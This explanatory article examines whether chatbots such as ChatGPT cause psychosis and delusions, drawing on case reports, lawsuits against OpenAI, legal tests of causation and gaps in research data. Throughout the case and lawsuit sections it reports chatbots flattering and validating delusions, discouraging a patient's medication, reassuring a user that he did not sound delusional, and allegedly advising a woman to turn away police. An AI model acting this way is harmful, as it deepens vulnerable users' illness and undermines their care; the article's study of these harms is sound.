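The patient's symptoms went away when she stopped using the chatbot and returned after she resumed, which is the pattern doctors look for when they suspect a drug. But the symptoms followed the same pattern with methylphenidate, venlafaxine and lack of sleep, and they went away when she took an antipsychotic and returned after she stopped. Because all of these changed together, the pattern can't identify which one mattered.

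The second episode is relevant to sycophancy because Ms A found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. However, the second delusion partly repeated the first, so if GPT-4o had helped to form the belief about her brother, sleep loss alone might have revived it three months later.

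The evidence for a mechanism is the strongest part of the argument for attributing this case to the chatbot. Pierre and colleagues read the woman's extensive chat logs and concluded that the chatbot was not just the subject of her delusions but had clearly helped them form. That conclusion covers only the delusions, though. She also had pressured speech and racing thoughts, which her lack of sleep explains at least as well as the chatbot does.

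Under the WHO-UMC definitions, the chatbot's role in this case is "possible" but not "probable", because the other explanations are also plausible. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in the patient's care, told Live Science for its article *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. He is probably right, but it could have been one of several causes.

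### The man who had taken psilocybin

In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Sachin Shah and Hamilton Morrin describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He took psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total and talked intensively to GPT-4o. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

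ChatGPT's replies were more extravagant than those quoted in Ms A's case. When he asked whether he had "completed life", it told him that he had finished the first level of enlightenment. When he asked what mania was, it suggested that his wish for care was a sign that he wasn't manic. It kept replying this way after he reached the emergency department.

Even so, Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause. The man took them before the conversation began, and they can cause mania without any chatbot. He had also recently had gambling debts, stress at work and a bereavement. The two cases show that the worst replies aren't necessarily the strongest evidence of causation, because a chatbot can respond terribly to someone who is already very ill for another reason.

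His recovery doesn't identify the cause either. The hospital's care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT", but he also took an antipsychotic, olanzapine, and began to sleep. He later stopped the olanzapine and still recovered, which suggests that he didn't need it by then. This doesn't show whether the ban on ChatGPT helped, because he was also staying off psychedelic drugs.

The chatbot's influence on particular decisions may be easier to judge than its influence on the illness. ChatGPT discouraged the patient from taking olanzapine, and when he refused it in the emergency department, he cited advice from a chatbot. That is fairly direct evidence of influence, but he might have refused anyway. He later turned down another drug, clonazepam, and stopped olanzapine against medical advice at a time when he was using chatbots much less.

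After recovering, he gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. A better reply was therefore possible, but he might not have taken the advice, since by his own account he was ignoring his doctors, family and friends.

### What a chat log can show

Researchers have coded hundreds of thousands of messages to look for general patterns, but chat logs can also be used to study a single case. The first thing to check is who introduced an idea. Ms A raised the possibility of an AI version of her brother, and the chatbot added the resurrection tools. This also matters in a lawsuit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*,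 his father says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count shows how prominent the theme was, but the messages must be read in sequence to see who kept returning to it.

A log also shows whether the chatbot challenged the person, and what happened next. ChatGPT gave the man who had taken psilocybin some sensible advice, including that he should sleep and not leave his job without a plan, but it also offered him branding ideas for publicising his revelations. Quoting only the advice or only the branding ideas would misrepresent the conversation.

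Finally, a log can record how sure the person was at different times. Allan Brooks alleges that he asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether he sounded delusional, and that it reassured him. Someone who keeps asking isn't fully convinced, so a different answer might have mattered most at those moments. His belief collapsed after Gemini contradicted it, which suggests that it depended partly on what chatbots told him. But he may have consulted Gemini because he was already losing confidence.

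Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with mania and delusions after a week of total insomnia. Her parents found thousands of messages going back three months, in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also drank highly caffeinated energy drinks, had a family history of mood disorders and probably had a viral illness. After a later depressive episode, doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. The dates of the messages show that the conversations began well before the crisis, but they can't show whether she would have developed bipolar disorder anyway.

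#### What a log leaves out

Chat logs leave out most of what doctors need to know about other causes. Ms A might mention in her messages that she was tired, but the messages wouldn't reliably record her sleep, her medication or how she seemed to her colleagues. A friend's phone call can also change someone's mind without appearing in the chat.

The log may also be incomplete. Shah and Morrin found no sign in the transcript that their patient had asked for such supportive replies, but note that he could have done so in a separate chat they didn't have. Cross-chat memory and custom instructions can also affect replies without appearing in the conversation. And a message may be a joke, fiction or a test of the chatbot rather than a sincere statement of belief. To establish a person's earlier mental state, a psychiatrist would need to interview people who knew them and read their medical records.

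### How the law defines a cause

Courts have to decide a case even when doctors can say only that a chatbot possibly caused the harm. In an American civil case, the person suing usually has to show that their account is more than 50% likely to be true.

The basic rule is the "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Scientists make the same comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a suit that explicitly uses this test. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that neither death would have occurred but for his "relationship" with ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. According to the complaint, he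 had also gone through a divorce and struggled with alcohol, and OpenAI could offer either as another explanation.

Population figures can help with this test. If an illness is *R* times as common among chatbot users as among otherwise identical people who don't use them, and chatbots neither prevent cases nor bring forward ones that would have come later, then:

*chance that the chatbot made the difference for one ill user = (R − 1) ÷ R*

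In the earlier example of 30 first episodes instead of 20, *R* is 1.5 and the chance is one in three. If chatbots doubled the risk, the chance would be exactly one in two. Someone relying on statistics alone would therefore have to show that the risk had more than doubled, a benchmark some American courts have used for toxic substances. Nobody has a reliable value of *R* for chatbots and psychosis, so the plaintiffs must rely mainly on evidence about the individual.

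The "but for" test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither counts as a cause under this test. For this reason, courts in California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are, ask whether the conduct was a **substantial factor**, meaning that it contributed more than trivially to the harm, even if it wasn't the only cause. In most cases, though, conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

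American courts generally hold defendants responsible for the harm they cause even if a less vulnerable person would have escaped it. This helps plaintiffs such as Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder. His suit, as described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he already had. He would still have to distinguish this worsening from the ordinary course of his illness.

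A jury may also divide responsibility, for example by assigning 70% to a company and 30% to the person harmed. These percentages express how blameworthy each side was, not how much of a delusion the chatbot produced.

#### Foreseeability and intervening acts

Defendants are generally liable only for kinds of harm they could have foreseen. Østergaard's 2023 warning about delusions and OpenAI's own account of its sycophantic update in April 2025 could both help plaintiffs show this, although OpenAI's account can only show what the company knew from that point on. Evidence that OpenAI could have expected a harm can't show that this harm is what happened to a particular user.

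An **intervening act** is something that happens between the defendant's conduct and the harm, such as another person's crime. If it is independent and unforeseeable enough, it can end the defendant's responsibility. Courts have often treated suicide as an intervening act of this kind, but they have made exceptions, for instance where the defendant's conduct left the person unable to resist the impulse. Plaintiffs therefore have reason to argue that the chatbot helped produce the state of mind in which the person acted.

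A chatbot may have caused one harm in a case but not another. The estates of Soelberg and his mother, Adams, are suing separately. OpenAI asked for the Soelberg estate's suit to be dismissed as a duplicate of the Adams estate's, but a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused in April 2026. He reasoned that whether the model caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide, and he didn't decide either question.

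### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility, and its arguments correspond closely to the parts of the legal test.

OpenAI says that Adam had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. This bears on the "but for" question because he might have died even without the chatbot. But he had survived those years, so his parents can argue that something changed. OpenAI adds that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services or people he trusted more than 100 times. That doesn't contradict his parents' account, because a long chat log can contain both these referrals and replies that undermined them. A jury would have to look at what the chatbot wrote at the most dangerous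 moments and how he responded.

OpenAI also attributes the harm to Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, in a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. His parents could reply that a company with hundreds of millions of users should expect some of them to be suicidal teenagers.

### The suits that allege delusions

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Four concern deaths by suicide and three concern people who survived delusions. In *Fatal deception*, Bélisle-Pipon (2026) summarises the allegations, which no court has tested. He is not neutral, since all seven complaints cite an earlier paper of his.

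- **Hannah Madden**, 32, alleges that ChatGPT impersonated divine beings, encouraged her to leave her job and advised her to turn away police who came to check on her. She says she suffered psychosis and financial ruin.
- **Jacob Irwin**, 30, alleges that it praised his theory of faster-than-light travel. He spent 63 days in psychiatric hospital care.
- **Allan Brooks**, 48, alleges that it convinced him of his mathematical discovery and urged him to buy a subscription to continue the work.

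When these suits were filed, OpenAI said it was reviewing them and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations and guide people towards real-world support. The plaintiffs' claims depend on how ChatGPT behaved with them, but this statement only describes how OpenAI wants it to behave.

The three claims wouldn't all need the same proof. Madden could try to show that she left her job because of ChatGPT's advice, even if ChatGPT didn't cause her psychosis. Irwin's claim about his time in hospital depends more on whether he would have become manic anyway. Brooks's claim is the easiest of the three to assess because his episode was short, the log is detailed and, by his own account, he had no earlier mental illness. A psychiatrist would still need to look for causes that the log doesn't record.

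#### Where the cases stand

In February 2026, a California court ordered the coordination of 12 cases against OpenAI, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports. Under such an order, one judge handles trial preparations because the cases raise common questions, such as how OpenAI designed and tested GPT-4o. Whether ChatGPT harmed the person involved is a separate question in each case.

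In October 2026, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works alleged in new lawsuits that months of manipulation by ChatGPT had made them psychotic, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI calls it a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability. If the plaintiffs win that argument, they may not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they will still have to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm. The coordinated cases appear to have produced no ruling on causation so far.

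### Why a verdict won't settle the science

We can learn very little about cause from a settlement. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence's point of view, notes that *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case against Character.AI's developer, settled before the court reached the merits. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing, and a family may accept because they need the money or can't face years of litigation.

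A verdict is more informative, but a company can win even if its chatbot caused the harm. A court might decide that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, that the law protects its output as speech, or that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Even perfectly reasoned verdicts could give a misleading count of the people harmed by chatbots. Suppose that 100 people sue, and that the evidence in each case makes it 60% likely that the chatbot caused the harm. Every jury should find for the plaintiff, although the chatbot did not cause the harm in about 40 cases. At 40%, every plaintiff should lose, although the chatbot harmed about 40 of them. The people who sue are also not a random sample of users, because lawyers prefer cases with serious injuries and damning chat logs.

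Researchers could still learn a lot from a trial if it made complete logs, medical histories and OpenAI's internal tests public, but a settlement could keep all three private.

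## Which missing data limit causal claims?

To estimate a chatbot's effect on mental health, researchers need to know what each person used (the exposure), what happened to their health (the outcome), how similar people fared with a different chatbot or none (the comparison group), and whether the chatbot use or the health problem came first (the timing). Each of the main studies of AI-associated delusions lacks at least one of these. Some gaps make chatbots look more harmful than they are, while others hide real harm.

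### Exposure: which chatbot, with which settings?

The chat logs of 19 harmed users are the most detailed record of delusional spirals, but Moore and colleagues couldn't identify the model that nine of them had used. Mehta and colleagues, who analysed almost the same messages, couldn't identify it for eight. Of the other 11, ten mostly used GPT-4o and one used GPT-5, far too few to compare the two models.

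A larger study that guessed the missing versions could easily underestimate a model's effect. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 users of a sycophantic model become deluded, compared with ten in every 100,000 users of a neutral one, and that equal numbers use each. If the records list a quarter of each group under the wrong model, the rates per 100,000 will appear to be:

*recorded as sycophantic: 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 10 = 17.5*

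*recorded as neutral: 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 12.5*

Mistakes about which model people used can make an effect look smaller than it is. If a sycophantic model doubled the risk of harm, for example, records with such mistakes could show an increase of only 40%. Mistakes can also exaggerate an effect if they are more common among people who fell ill. GPT-4o became notorious in 2025, so someone who became deluded that year may wrongly assume they were using it, while a healthy user has no reason to think about which model they used.

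Studies also need to record the model's version, not just its name, because GPT-5 behaved very differently in October 2025 than it had in August. A study that treated both versions as one model would average their effects and underestimate the harm from the worse one.

Data on memory settings are also missing. In its form for relatives and friends, the Human Line Project asked which platform the person used, but not about the model version or memory. Even a record of the setting could mislead. One of the 19 users got the chatbot to write a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into multiple conversations. If this person had turned memory off, a study would count those chats as separate although the same message shaped all of them, which would make memory look less important than it was.

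Health records can omit a patient's chatbot use. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents learned only months later that she had been confiding in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry, when her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation on her laptop. Her human therapist had not known that she was suicidal. A study based on her clinical notes would probably have counted her as a non-user. If many records are like hers, such studies will underestimate any link between chatbots and suicide. Her case doesn't show that ChatGPT contributed to her death.

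Clinicians can create the opposite bias if they ask about chatbot use mainly when a patient's delusion concerns AI. Chatbot users with other delusions or none would then look like non-users, and chatbots would seem more closely tied to AI-related delusions than they are.

### Outcome: who is actually ill?

Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses for most of their participants, and Morrin and colleagues could not verify any diagnosis in their 185 reports. Journalists had confirmed that some of the events in the chat logs happened, but that doesn't establish what illness, if any, the person had. Without diagnoses, a study may group mania, drug-induced psychosis and eccentric but harmless beliefs together. If chatbots affect only one of these, combining them will make the effect look smaller.

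Researchers without diagnoses often rely on pairs of raters, and use Cohen's kappa to measure how far the two agree beyond chance:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each used every category as often as before but assigned them at random. Morrin and colleagues' raters chose between four categories, from "present" to "explicitly absent". Their 70.8% agreement about delusions and kappa of 0.52 imply that chance alone would have produced about 39% agreement:

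*(0.708 − 0.39) ÷ (1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.52*

The raters therefore achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Raters can agree on a high percentage of reports and still have a low kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. The raters agreed in 93.5% of reports about whether the person had lost sleep, and in 93.5% about whether anyone had harmed others, but kappa was 0.80 for sleep and 0.27 for harm to others. Harm to others is so rare that two raters who nearly always choose "not mentioned" will agree about 91% of the time by chance. The raters disagreed about it in 12 reports, and the final count of reports describing it was only five.

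Rating errors unrelated to the chatbot will make a real difference between groups harder to detect. However, the same raters used the same short account to judge both whether a person was deluded and whether the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. A rater who reads that a chatbot called a man a prophet may be more likely to classify him as deluded, which would exaggerate the link between validation and delusions. To avoid this, one rater could judge the person's condition without seeing the chatbot's replies, and another could judge only the replies.

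#### Looking for rare cases with a classifier

Companies have too many conversations for people to read, so they use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. A classifier's **sensitivity** is the share of affected users it flags, and its **specificity** is the share of unaffected users it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that 0.07% of users are truly affected, the same share as in OpenAI's weekly estimate for psychosis or mania, and that a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. These accuracy figures are illustrative and don't describe OpenAI's system. Among a million users, the results would be:

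| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 999 | 1,629 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 998,301 | 998,371 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 39% of the flagged users (630 of 1,629) are true cases. The classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 unaffected users, but unaffected users outnumber affected ones by more than 1,400 to 1.

False alarms would also hide part of the effect of a harmful update. If an update doubled the number of affected users to 1,400, the classifier would flag 1,260 of them and still raise about 999 false alarms. The number of flagged users would rise by only about two-fifths, from 1,629 to 2,259.

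An update could also change how often the classifier is wrong. If a new model wrote more dramatically and the classifier used its replies as input, false alarms might double. The number of flagged users would then rise by 61% even if no more users had become ill.

Human reviewers can measure a classifier's false alarms by checking the messages it flags. Moore and colleagues did this with their AI model and confirmed 69 of the 81 messages it had labeled suicidal (85%), but only 82 of the 133 it had labeled violent (62%). This check couldn't reveal messages the model had missed, such as those that used a euphemism for suicide.

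Missed cases are much harder to count. In the example, about one in 14,000 unflagged users is affected, so reviewers would have to assess tens of thousands of people to find a few. They would also need information from outside the chat, because even a correctly labelled message does not establish a diagnosis. Mehta and colleagues warn that religious, fictional and joking statements are especially easy to misclassify, and they consider their method unsuitable for diagnosing people or screening a population.

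### Comparison group: who never enters the data?

Many of the people in these studies came through support groups and journalists, who were looking for cases of harm. The samples also overlap. The Human Line Project supplied the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied and some of the 19 users' chat logs, and two research teams that share many members analysed those logs. Journalists referred some of the 19, and Moore and colleagues thank Allan Brooks, who is suing OpenAI, for helping to connect them with participants. If several of these studies find the same pattern, that may partly reflect how they found their participants.

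A study of harmed users alone can't show that sycophancy is more common among them than among other users. Suppose that 80% of harmed users had a highly sycophantic chatbot. What this means depends on a number that the study doesn't contain:

| Unharmed users with a highly sycophantic chatbot | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| 50% | Sycophancy is more common among harmed users |
| 80% | No difference |
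| 90% | Sycophancy is less common among harmed users |

Adding unharmed users wouldn't solve the problem if people come forward partly because of what the chatbot wrote. If 500 of 1,000 harmed users had a sycophantic chatbot, and so did half of unharmed users, sycophancy would have no link to harm. But a shocking transcript gives a person something to show a journalist or lawyer. If 40% of the harmed users with a sycophantic chatbot come forward, compared with 10% of the other harmed users, researchers will see 200 people with a sycophantic chatbot and 50 without one. Sycophancy will then appear in 80% of the harmed sample and 50% of the unharmed one.

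Selection can also hide harm, because people who still believe their delusions are unlikely to volunteer for a study of harmed users. Such a study will leave out anyone whom a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor in time, so it can't show whether chatbots prevent some illness as well as cause it.

A better comparison group would be a random sample of people who used the same product in the same months and discussed similar subjects. Matching people on hours of use could remove part of sycophancy's effect, so researchers should report results with and without that matching.

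### Timing: which came first?

In Morrin and colleagues' reports, people had used chatbots for a median of 12 months and had symptoms for a median of four months. These medians come from different sets of people (64 reports for chatbot use and 84 for symptoms), so we can't subtract one from the other to find how long people usually used chatbots before their symptoms began.

Even a real gap of eight months could be misleading. Someone might use ChatGPT for recipes for most of a year, start to feel watched, and only then begin asking it about surveillance. If researchers counted exposure from the first recipe request, it would seem to come before the illness. Dating the illness from a hospital admission has the same effect. Both choices hide reverse causation and overstate the chatbot's role.

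An incomplete chat log can instead make a chatbot's influence look smaller than it was. Moore and colleagues note that their logs often don't cover a person's whole history with chatbots. If a user developed a theory with a chatbot in March but the surviving log begins in May, the user will seem to have brought the theory to the conversation.

### Who holds the missing data?

| Holder | What it has | What it usually lacks |
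|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Conversations, model versions, settings and exact times, including for unharmed users | Diagnoses, and what happens after people stop using the product |
| Health services | Diagnoses, treatments and admission dates | Chatbot use, unless someone mentions it |
| Researchers with donated transcripts | The text of many conversations | Unharmed users, diagnoses and complete histories |
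| Support groups | Accounts of how people's lives changed | Verified diagnoses and details of the model |

As of December 2026, outsiders still depend largely on what the companies choose to publish. In October, Chakarian (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI had released its first report on teenagers' use. Such reports are useful, but a company that publishes voluntarily can choose the definitions, the period and the comparison.

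Regulators collect reports of suspected drug side effects. NPR points out that general chatbots are not regulated as health technology, although many people use them for mental health support. Morrin and colleagues analysed the support group's reports because they had no surveillance data.

#### American laws

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, already applies, but annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention don't begin until 1 July 2027 (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). Companies will have to describe their safety protocols and state how many times they referred users to crisis services. The reports will contain no personal information about users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Built In reports that lawmakers dropped requirements for outside audits and for a count of how often minors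 expressed suicidal thoughts.

The number of referrals will be a poor measure of harm. It could double because there are more suicidal users, more users in total or better detection. A chatbot that failed to recognise any suicidal messages would make no referrals and so appear harmless by this measure.

A newer Californian law, SB 1119, goes further for children. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Companies that let children use a companion chatbot must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed version. The law also requires independent audits and an incident reporting system, which the state's Attorney General will oversee, according to a California State Senate press release.

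A June 2026 version of the California bill would let consumers submit complaints through a public system and let qualified researchers see the confidential audit reports. It would give the Attorney General until January 2028 to write the audit rules. The final law may differ.

SB 1119 might unintentionally create a useful comparison group. Its default settings for children limit use to two hours a day and, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over, turn off memory between conversations. Researchers could compare users just under 18 with users just over 18, who should otherwise be similar. But several protections end at 18, so researchers couldn't tell which one caused any difference between the groups.

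Elsewhere in the United States, lawmakers have not made reporting harm a priority. According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii had taken effect by September. The 12 laws mostly concern telling users they are talking to AI, protecting minors, responding to crises and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

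#### European access for researchers

European researchers may soon get more data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT would face the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, which apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with these rules, which include assessing and reducing risks to users' mental well-being.

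Approved researchers will then be able to request data from OpenAI to study such risks (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). However, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and it is unclear whether the rules fully cover ordinary chats. If they don't, researchers might learn which websites ChatGPT recommends but not how it responds to someone who thinks he is being followed. Researchers without special approval will be entitled only to publicly accessible data, which is little help when the relevant conversations are private.

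### Can researchers see the data without exposing the users?

Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data about harm with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. They also ask for borderline cases, in which someone's use looked worrying but led to no reported harm. These would supply part of the missing comparison group. They also want companies to publish all results of safety experiments, since publishing only the reassuring ones would make chatbots look safer than they are.

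The privacy objection is serious. People who knew Sophie Rottenberg would probably recognise her from 1,800 pages of conversation even with her name deleted. Mehta and colleagues warn that automated labels could stigmatise people or lead companies to restrict their accounts, and that similar methods could help someone find and exploit vulnerable users.

Protecting privacy limits what researchers can check, though. The Human Line Project removed names and contact details before sharing its reports, so Morrin and colleagues couldn't ask anyone for a missing date or diagnosis. Mehta and colleagues plan to release their labels but not the text or times of the messages, so other researchers will be able to rerun the statistics but not check whether a message was really delusional or was sent in the middle of the night. Asking for consent can also bias a study, because people who feel persecuted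 may be the least willing to share their chats.

Some of the missing information is less sensitive than the conversations. With a patient's consent, a company could give a hospital the model versions, memory settings and daily hours of use without sharing any conversation text. Researchers could then analyse these alongside the patient's medical records on a secure system without taking copies. They could compare models and amounts of use this way, but a person or a program would still have to read the chatbot's replies to measure sycophancy.
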